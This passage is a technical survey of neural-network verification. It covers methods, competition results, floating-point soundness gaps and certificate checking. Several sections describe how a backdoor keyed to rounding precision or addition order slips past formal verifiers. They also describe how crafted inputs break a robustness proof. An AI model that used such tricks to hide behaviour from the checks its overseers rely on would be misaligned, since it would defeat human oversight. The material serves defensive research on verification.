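At (0, 0) the right-hand side is 1, so the method is inconclusive. This point is not a counterexample, since f(0, 0) = 0.

Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 settles the question:

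if x1 ≥ x2, then f − x1 − x2 = (x1 − x2) − x1 − x2 = −2·x2 ≤ 0

if x1 < x2, then f − x1 − x2 = (x2 − x1) − x1 − x2 = −2·x1 ≤ 0

In branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound for a case, closes the case if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the case and tries again on each part. For ReLU networks, this process must end by the time every unit's state is fixed, though ideally most cases close long before then.

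One split was enough here because z2 = −z1, so the sign of z1 fixes both units. A verifier that doesn't use this relation and fixes one unit at a time has to prove four cases instead of two. Its bound on f − x1 − x2 reaches 1 before any split and 1/2 after it fixes the first unit, and falls to 0 only after it fixes the second.

A verifier can also cut the input domain into smaller boxes. This often works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but it never finishes proving that f ≤ x1 + x2. In the corner square where both inputs lie between 0 and h, the linear upper bound on f is h, so the bound on f − x1 − x2 at (0, 0) is also h, which is positive however small the square is. With a little slack, the proof can finish. Squares with sides of 0.01 are small enough to prove f ≤ x1 + x2 + 0.01.

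Case splitting can also show what an unfamiliar network computes. Bollig gives this example, whose weights look like the result of training:

N(x1, x2) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2) + 0.07

N returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it might approximate the maximum, but two outputs can't establish bounds on its error for other inputs. Three on/off patterns cover the square where both inputs are between 0 and 1. Comparing the linear formula for each pattern with the larger input shows that N exceeds the true maximum by between 0.062 and 0.149 throughout this square. The error is largest at (1, 0), where N returns 1.1483.

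### When the property is false

The claim f ≤ 0.9 is false, so no valid bound can prove it. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample before attempting a proof, because the search takes little compute. The search starts at some input and repeatedly moves in the direction that makes the violation worse, returning to the edge of the domain whenever a step leaves it. From (0.6, 0.3), f grows when x1 rises and x2 falls, so the search moves to (1, 0). Running the network once on that input gives f = 1, which confirms the counterexample.

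A search can get stuck if it starts where x1 = x2. Both activations are 0 there, and most software treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, so the search has no direction to follow. Tools therefore try many starting points, but even if every search fails, that doesn't prove the property holds for every input.

### Methods for larger networks

Most verifiers build on these ideas but come from different traditions. Abstract interpretation, which began as a way of analysing ordinary programs, replaces the exact set of values at each step with a simpler shape that contains it. The shape can be an interval or a zonotope, in which every value is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For f, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, so z1 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 and z2 = −z1. Each ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. The shared unknowns cancel in the sum, which gives [0, 1], the exact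 range of f.

Mixed-integer programming turns the question into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable d that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the activation z lies between l and u, the output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·d,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

With d = 1 these conditions force y = z, and with d = 0 they force y = 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then find the exact maximum of f − x1 − x2. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible y is u·(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line as before. In this sense, linear bounds are a relaxation of the exact problem that allows the on/off choices to be fractions.

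Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a logic solver, which chooses a combination of on and off units, with an arithmetic solver, which checks whether any input produces it. If no input does, the program records the conflict and skips every later combination that contains it. For f, it would record that z1 and z2 can't both be positive. A conflict between two units rules out a quarter of all on/off patterns, even in a network of 300 units.

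The strongest current tools combine several of these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch and bound. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound thousands of cases at once, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. PyRAT uses zonotopes and splits the inputs of small networks and the units of larger ones. NeuralSAT uses similar bounds and also records conflicts.

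The number of inputs and the number of units that can switch matter more to the choice of method than the size of the network.

| Method | Possible results | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | counterexample or no answer | before any attempt at a proof |
| Intervals | proof or no answer | for tiny domains, or networks trained to have tight intervals |
| Linear bounds or zonotopes | proof or no answer | for large networks and small changes to one input |
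| Mixed-integer programming | proof or counterexample | when few units can switch, or the exact maximum matters |
| SMT solving | proof or counterexample | when the property combines many conditions with "and" and "or" |
| Branch and bound on inputs | proof, counterexample or no end | for a handful of inputs |
| Branch and bound on units | proof or counterexample | for large ReLU networks, given a GPU |

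The results in the table assume unlimited time and exact arithmetic. Real tools round numbers and contain bugs, which the next section covers.

Simple methods can settle many verification questions. SuperSimple, a competition entry that runs a gradient search and then computes linear bounds, with no splitting, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007 against 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). Methods that take more computation are needed mostly when the property is true.

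### Why some questions stay hard

Branch and bound always finishes on a ReLU network, but it may have to go through every on/off pattern. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which gives reason to doubt that any method avoids this kind of difficulty altogether.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time.

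The counterexample problem is in NP because an on/off pattern of the units can serve as a certificate. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether some input in the domain produces this pattern and violates the specification.

The harder half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and clauses such as "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or r". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values for the variables makes every clause true. The following version of the translation needs one hidden layer.

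Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a unit that returns 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true:

"p or q or r" becomes ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

"not p or not q or r" becomes ReLU(p + q − r − 1)

The network's first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. This isn't enough, because an input of 0.5 for every variable also switches off both clause units. A second output rules out such values:

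y2 = the sum, over all variables p, of ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1)

Each term equals p up to 0.5 and 1 − p after that, so it is zero only when p is 0 or 1. If the specification is that no input gives both y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, a counterexample is exactly an assignment that makes the whole formula true. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has c + 2v hidden units, so the translation is quick. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

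Until recently, the same translation supported a stronger conclusion. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) time in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. The hard formulas need only a number of clauses proportional to n, so the number of units in their networks is also proportional to n. If the hypothesis were true, every complete verifier would need time exponential in the number of units for some networks.

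In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. This argument for exponential time therefore no longer holds. The NP-completeness proof still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. It implies that a polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks exists if and only if P = NP, which is still an open problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's June 2026 claim that a complete verifier must use branch and bound with an exponential worst case describes the known algorithms, but it doesn't follow from NP-completeness alone.

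A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would not automatically make verifiers faster. Translating a network into a 3-SAT formula means encoding the arithmetic on its weights, which can take many variables per unit. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables may therefore be slower than checking all the patterns. Subexponential running times can also be enormous. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) is about 2^50,000 when n is a million.

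NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to verify. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed 100 networks to VNN-COMP that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using a translation of the same size as the one above. Four tools settled all 100 in 2026, with a limit of about 100 seconds per network.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

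The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have been a verification benchmark since 2017. Reluplex is an SMT solver that delays deciding whether each unit is on or off. It lets a trial solution violate the ReLU rule for some units, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only for units that need repeated repair. In the original tests on the ACAS Xu networks, verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish.

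VNN-COMP now uses 186 combinations of these networks and properties, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2026 three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45, in all of which the property holds. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since Reluplex did not use a GPU. The networks also have only five inputs, so splitting the domain works unusually well on them.

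### What the competitions have measured

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Each "instance" consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and an incorrect answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

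*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won, settling 2,575 instances, while NeuralSAT settled 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. Image networks were much harder to verify than aircraft controllers. On two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 robustness questions within 100 seconds each.

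In July 2026 the main track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of them, left 208 unanswered and lost points for one incorrect answer.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
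| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, an image classifier, was the largest network in the competition. Its 18 properties cover changes to as few as one pixel value and as many as all 150,528. The tools had an average of 20 minutes for each property, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18.

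The table also shows that a network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, yet the tools left more than a third of the questions about them unanswered. Self-attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so fixing the state of every ReLU does not make a transformer linear. The traffic-sign networks restrict weights or unit outputs to +1 and −1, and no tool proved any property of them.

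The way a network is written matters as well. Suppose that a unit's activation z always lies between 1 and 2, so that the unit is stable and ReLU(z) = z. Replacing it with

1.5 + ReLU(z − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z)

gives the same output for every input, but both of the new units switch inside the domain. The ReluSplitter benchmark consists partly of networks that its developers made harder by turning stable units into unstable ones in ways that leave the global behaviour unchanged. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 instances, but PyRAT settled only 94. Some of the difficulty of verification therefore comes from the arrangement of the units and not from what the network computes.

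Competition scores are a poor guide to the share of practical questions a tool could answer, because participants propose and vote on the benchmarks and often remove instances that are too easy. For the networks with 100 classes, the proposers left out every photograph that plain CROWN could verify.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran a fuller test, using α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be easy to verify. About 5% of the 60,000 runs reached the 1,000-second limit. The worst network classified 85% of its images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60% that the classification stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. The verifier ran out of time on a further 14%, so the true figure may be higher.

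ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, but this result needs caution. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed almost every image with a known one, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

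Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances without an incorrect answer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it in two months. Building a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, so adapting verifiers to new kinds of network may now take much less work.

The 2026 competition was the first to use version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard, which can express properties that involve several networks, or several runs of the same one. The fairness property for loan applicants is one example, because it compares the network's outputs for two applicants. An early set of 50 such properties tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning roughly that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Four tools found a counterexample to every property in the set.

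### Using more than one GPU

Memory limits how large a network these tools can handle. The standard implementation of CROWN keeps all of a network's weights and the tables of coefficients for its linear bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load, and tested both on two GPUs with 48 gigabytes each.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the calculations between the GPUs. On a network with 262,144 hidden units, it cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks the GPUs would have to exchange data constantly to compute linear bounds for the units in the middle, so the program used intervals for those units instead. This substitution shifted the bounds of the six-layer network by up to 792. The bounds remained sound, but bounds that loose will rarely prove a property.

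Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights among GPUs. Each GPU assembles a layer's full weights just before using them and discards them afterwards. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. The researchers also used this method to complete a proof for the larger of the two networks with 100 classes.

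Neither experiment shows that verification scales to hundreds of GPUs. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes for the individual units took up more memory than the weights, and sharding the weights doesn't reduce the memory used by the slopes. The number of cases also doubles with each additional unit to split, and extra GPUs can't compensate for that growth.

### The distance to language models

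The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest network in the vision-transformer benchmark. At four bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill 84 GPUs of the kind that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used, and the verifier would need more memory to store its bounds.

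Those small transformers were also simplified for verification. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, used two or three layers and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to bound. The networks classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Language models have dozens of layers, and linear bounds tend to loosen with each layer.

The properties to be proved differ even more than the sizes of the networks. Each proof about VGG-16 concerns small changes to one photograph. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a proof that its next word stays the same when a prompt changes slightly, which is much weaker than a proof that its answers are safe. A language model also feeds each word it produces back into its input, so a proof about one word does not cover a whole answer.

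The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, shows what is feasible today. One of its two networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units uses them to assign the sentence to one of two classes. The benchmark's developers generated rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

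A counterexample here is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. Conversely, a rewording that the developers did not generate may fall outside the box, where nothing has been proved. The proofs also cover only the small classifier. The developers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger models, which is realistic, but the larger model remains unverified.

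## Checking that the proof covers the program that runs

A verifier proves a statement about a formula over real numbers. The computer in an aircraft or a car stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, adds them in an order that depends on its hardware, and may use a compressed copy of the weights, so its output can differ from the formula's. The difference is too small to matter for most inputs, but a proof should cover every input. Researchers have found inputs, and built whole networks, for which the running program violates a property that a verifier had proved.

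### Rounding and the order of addition

Most of the networks in this section run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8:

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

Changing the order of addition can change a floating-point sum, though it wouldn't change the sum of the same real numbers. A unit's activation is computed from a long sum, which a graphics processor splits among many threads. The processor may combine the partial results in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

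The number of digits matters as well. The temperature alarm sounds when two readings differ by more than 0.1, so it should stay silent for readings of 0.4 and 0.3. In 64-bit arithmetic it sounds, because neither reading has an exact binary form. The computer stores 0.4 slightly too high and 0.3 slightly too low, which makes the difference 0.10000000000000003. In 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors make the difference slightly less than 0.1, and the alarm stays silent. An error this small doesn't matter in a temperature, but it means that a proof that is correct for exact arithmetic doesn't hold for the 64-bit program.

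### Proved robust, but misclassified

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration that this gap can be exploited systematically. They used standard robust training on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs, and attacked the results of MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming.

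The attack first darkens a photograph until darkening it by another ten-millionth or less would make the verifier's robustness proof fail. It then uses the verifier to find the image in the proved neighbourhood that comes closest to changing class. Finally, it randomly changes that image's pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by up to 0.0000002 until the running program misclassifies the image.

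Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset and five methods of computing the same network, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside a neighbourhood that MIPVerify had reported as safe. All five methods failed at least a few times. Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method that makes larger rounding errors, failed most often, accounting for 32 of the 82 cases.

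### Networks that behave differently on different machines

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce. A verifier can carefully account for its own rounding errors and still be only theoretically sound, because it bounds the exact real-number output rather than the deployed program's outputs.

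To show how far the running program can depart from what was proved, they built networks that detect which machine they are running on. They used a unit whose inputs are always 1, so its output is the sum of its weights and bias. Let ω be the number at which the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows to 2, which is 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^53 in 64-bit. With the 32-bit ω, the sum ω + 1 − ω comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Other sums reveal the order of addition. A program that adds 512 ones, then adds ω and subtracts it, gets 512. A program that starts with ω, adds the ones and then subtracts ω gets 0, because each 1 is lost in rounding.

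Szász and colleagues connected these detectors to a backdoor in a digit classifier. The classifier gets 98.11% of test images right normally and 0.11% with the backdoor active. They ran the networks that detect order in eight settings, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and one or ten images at a time. They then gave all the networks to eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN.

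| What activates the backdoor | Sum in the detector | Settings that activated it | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 32-bit arithmetic, or 64-bit in a second version | 8 of 8 |
| Order, easy to detect | four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Order, harder | 512 copies of 1/256, then ω − ω | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order, hardest | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

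On a GPU with the PyTorch library, the easy order network misclassified almost everything when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received ten at a time. An engineer might change the batch size without much thought.

The last row is weaker evidence than the others because none of the eight settings activated that backdoor. Szász and colleagues answer that nobody can list every order of operations a complex machine might use, so a practically sound verifier has to allow for all of them. The precision result doesn't depend on this argument, because all eight verifiers missed the precision backdoor and many programs run in 32-bit arithmetic.

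### Why practical soundness costs more

Interval arithmetic can allow for rounding if it adds the numbers in the same order as the program, but it can fail if the order differs. For example, ω may be so large that ω + 1 rounds to ω, even though ω + 2 can be stored exactly. Adding 1 + 1 + ω from left to right then gives exactly ω + 2, so the interval is that single point. A program that starts with ω and adds 1 twice rounds back to ω each time, so its answer of ω lies outside the interval.

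If the order is unknown, a verifier therefore has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Ten numbers can be grouped in 34,459,425 ways, and a unit may have thousands of inputs. Sorting the numbers doesn't help. Adding ω and three copies of 1.25 from the largest down gives ω + 6, while adding them from the smallest up gives ω + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general. Earlier researchers proved this for the similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error.

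A verifier doesn't need the exact extremes, however. If a program rounds each addition to the nearest 32-bit number, the total error in a sum of n numbers is at most

(n − 1) · 2^(−24) · (|x1| + … + |xn|)

in any order. A verifier could widen every sum by this amount at almost no cost in time. For ω + 1 − ω the allowance is about 4, so the interval would run from roughly −3 to 5 and include the 0 that activates the backdoor. The price is looser bounds at every layer, and a verifier with looser bounds proves fewer properties. The formula also assumes that the program adds plain products at a known precision. Winograd convolution rearranges the calculation and needs its own analysis.

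Szász and colleagues recommend deterministic deployment, where the program always adds numbers in the same known order. Ordinary bound propagation is then practically sound if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rule as the program. Fixing the order gives up some of the speed of parallel hardware, which may be acceptable for an aircraft controller but less so for a large model.

### Honest networks and untrusted ones

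Neither paper shows an accidental failure on an ordinary input. Jia and Rinard did not tamper with their networks, but they did construct their images. They adjusted each image to the limit of what the verifier could prove, then changed its pixels by less than a millionth. A camera that records 256 brightness levels changes a pixel in steps of about 0.004, roughly 20,000 times larger. A driver will probably never encounter such an image, but an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network could use one.

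The owner of a network that wasn't built to fool the verifier can also require proof that the right class's score exceeds every other score by more than rounding error could account for. Loose bounds sometimes provide such a margin unintentionally. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened versions, so the attack had no false proof to exploit.

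The margin has to be calculated for each network. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing it, for example by proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. They built a network on which CROWN gives a wrong result. Its last unit only just stays at 0 in real arithmetic, and the competing score is a constant 0.0000001. Rounding errors are enough to push the unit above that constant and change the class. Another layer can multiply the scores by ten million, so that they look normal and any fixed margin is useless.

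The danger is therefore greatest when a network comes from someone else. A hospital that buys a classifier with a proof of robustness can't assume that its supplier, or an earlier supplier, chose the weights in good faith.

### Quantised networks

Engineers often quantise a network before installing it, which means that they round its weights to a small set of values, such as 8-bit integers, to save memory and power. This changes the function far more than floating-point rounding does. Bollig's small network N, which approximates the larger of its two inputs, exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.149 on the unit square. If we round all its weights and its constant to one decimal place, its output at (1, 0) becomes

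0.2 · 0.3 + 1.0 · 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.16

which is 0.16 too high. The proof for the original weights was correct and doesn't hold for the rounded ones.

Quantisation helps if the engineer does it before the proof. Integer addition is exact as long as the numbers don't overflow, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. Jia and Rinard describe a version that still runs on floating-point hardware. All activations are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another, so every exact weighted sum is a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. If that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error completely.

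This makes the arithmetic easy to describe, but it doesn't make the network easy to verify. The traffic-sign networks are heavily quantised, and no tool in the 2026 competition proved anything about them.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. If one tool in the VNN-COMP competition reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample, and a valid one settles the dispute. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten this rule in 2026 because earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance. The tolerance in effect relaxed the property, so one tool could correctly prove the original while another correctly refuted the relaxed version.

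The input must now lie exactly within the domain, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input keeps its points, but the organisers don't penalise a rival tool that reported a proof. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so in borderline cases the verdict is about that version of the software.

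A false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every vision transformer in the competition, and the organisers learned only later that the results were unsound. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports a proof if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes such answers as unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs and counted only two incorrect results. A low error count is therefore poor evidence of soundness.

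Benchmarks with known answers are a better check. Edoardo Manino knew before any tool ran which half of his 100 logic-formula networks have a counterexample. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted counterexamples in networks that look robust. They picked a random point near the edge of each input's neighbourhood and trained the network to misclassify that point while classifying the rest of the neighbourhood correctly. They then attacked the network from up to 1,000 starting points, with up to 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample that an attack found. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. They mixed these with ordinary questions so that a developer couldn't assume every property was false.

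The planted points contradict proofs reported by three well-known verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on the same networks, which contain a layer that averages small patches of an image. Both tools rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if neighbouring patches never overlapped. The patches in these networks do overlap, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, failed on the transformers and on one other network, and nobody has established why.

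The shared bug shows that two verifiers can make the same mistake if they use the same library, so their agreement does not by itself confirm a result.

The 2025 competition included a version of this benchmark, but Kaulen and colleagues state in its description that every property in it is false. That makes bugs easy to spot, but it also lets a developer tune a tool to avoid reporting proofs on this benchmark.

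### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. A verifier can also make its proofs checkable by writing a certificate that a much smaller program checks line by line.

The two-case proof that the distance network satisfies f ≤ x1 + x2 is short enough to serve as a certificate. The checker confirms that the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2 cover the whole domain, that the formula given for f − x1 − x2 in each case matches the network, and that neither formula can be positive. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases. For a larger network, the certificate also lists the slopes of the linear bounds. A GPU may have taken minutes to adjust these slopes, but the checker can simply substitute them. A bug in the search can then waste time or make the verifier miss a proof, but the checker will accept a false proof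 only if it has a bug too.

Certificates grow with the number of cases, so a proof that needed a million splits has a very long certificate. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing verifiers write certificates only for their own method. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a long-term goal of the VNN-COMP competition. Until then, confidence in a proof reported there depends on the tool's reputation and on other tools not having refuted the result.

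### TorchLean

A certificate checker still needs a definition of the network, which is often a converted copy. Engineers typically train a network in PyTorch, export it to a common file format called ONNX, and give that file to the verifier. Each conversion can change the function the network computes. For example, an exporter that records one run of the program misses any branch that the run didn't take.

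*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these conversions by defining the network inside Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its small core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. A user writes a network in TorchLean much as in PyTorch. TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations, each with a mathematical definition, and uses the same graph to run the network, train it and bound its outputs.

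The definitions include details that ordinary software leaves implicit. The dimensions of every table of numbers are part of its type, so Lean rejects a network before it runs if its layers don't fit together. The same graph can work with real numbers, intervals or 32-bit numbers. For the 32-bit version, George and colleagues wrote a bit-by-bit model of the floating-point standard. They proved that each basic operation in the model gives the real-number result, rounded, as long as nothing overflows.

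An outside tool such as α,β-CROWN can supply bounds and slopes as a certificate. TorchLean recomputes each step and accepts the certificate only if the bounds agree. This check doesn't rely on the outside tool being free of bugs, so the tool can be optimized for speed.

The results so far are modest. On 30 robustness questions about handwritten digits, TorchLean's own interval method proved none and its linear bounds proved 6, while an outside program on a GPU found bounds for 13. Even the 6 proved results rely on unproved rounding in the checker itself, because the runs used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about. The bit-by-bit model avoids this problem but is much slower. In one experiment on training a controller, a step took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with that model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

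George and colleagues identify parts of TorchLean that their proofs do not cover. TorchLean can run networks on a GPU, but it calls ordinary GPU code to do so. They assume that this code matches the definitions, and engineers can test that assumption. A network loaded from an ONNX file also passes through an unverified conversion script.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the main obstacle to a system like TorchLean was labour. Every new kind of layer needs a definition, a rule for bounding it and a machine-checked proof that the rule is sound, and few people can write such proofs. AI systems can now write them, as OpenAI's did when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Proving that a certificate checker is correct, or that a rule for self-attention is sound, is more routine, so it should come to require much less human labour. Verified checkers also make it safer to use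 verifiers written by AI, such as Vibecheck, because nobody has to trust the code that searches for the proof.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the cases that branch and bound has to check for a particular network. It also can't show that a GPU adds numbers in the order that a Lean definition assumes. That order depends on the physical device and its maker's software, so engineers have to establish it through documentation, measurement or a simpler design.

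The statement of a theorem about a deployed network needs careful checking because it depends on the definitions of every layer, the rounding rule, the domain and thousands or millions of weights. It is harder to check than a theorem of pure mathematics, which may fit on one line. If the statement uses the wrong padding at the edge of an image, an AI system can still produce a valid proof of it, and Lean will accept that proof.

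### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who receives a proof and a running system has to establish that they concern the same function. Five things need to match.

| Item | What to ask for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A cryptographic fingerprint of the weight file, taken from both the proof and the installed system | Someone retrained or quantised the network after the proof |
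| Arithmetic | The precision of every layer, the rounding rule, and a proved margin larger than the rounding error | The proof holds for real numbers and fails in 32 bits |
| Software version | The versions of the verifier, the exporter and the library that runs the network, with a checked certificate if there is one | An update changes how a layer works, or the verifier had a known bug |
| Preprocessing | The code that turns sensor readings into network inputs, with its units and scaling | The program supplies inputs that the proof interprets differently |
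| Hardware | The processor, the batch size, and whether the order of addition is fixed | A different machine adds in a different order |

Preprocessing is the easiest of these to overlook because it happens before the network runs. The ACAS Xu networks take angles in radians. If the aircraft's software supplied degrees, an intruder 3 degrees from straight ahead would be entered as 3 radians, which is almost directly behind. Every proof about the network would still be correct, but its advice would be based on the wrong position for the intruder.

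The reviewer can also run the installed system on a few thousand stored inputs and compare its outputs, bit by bit, with those of the program that the proof describes. A mismatch shows that something in the table differs. Agreement on these inputs doesn't show that the outputs would agree on others, and a backdoor that depends on batch size will stay hidden unless the comparison uses the same batch sizes as the installed system.

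## Estimating failure rates by testing

Nobody can yet prove that a pedestrian detector or a language model behaves acceptably for every input, but engineers can run it on many inputs and count the failures. Under certain assumptions, this count gives an upper bound on how often failures occur, though it rarely shows that a failure is impossible. Testing requires no knowledge of the network's units, only the ability to run the network and judge its outputs.

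### What n tests without a failure show

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and engineers draw n test inputs at random from the same population. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The engineers can work out which failure rate would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

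p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. After n tests without a failure, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred tests without a failure give a limit of 1%, and three million give a limit of one in a million. If one of the n tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. If none fail, the limit for 99.9% confidence is about 6.9/n.

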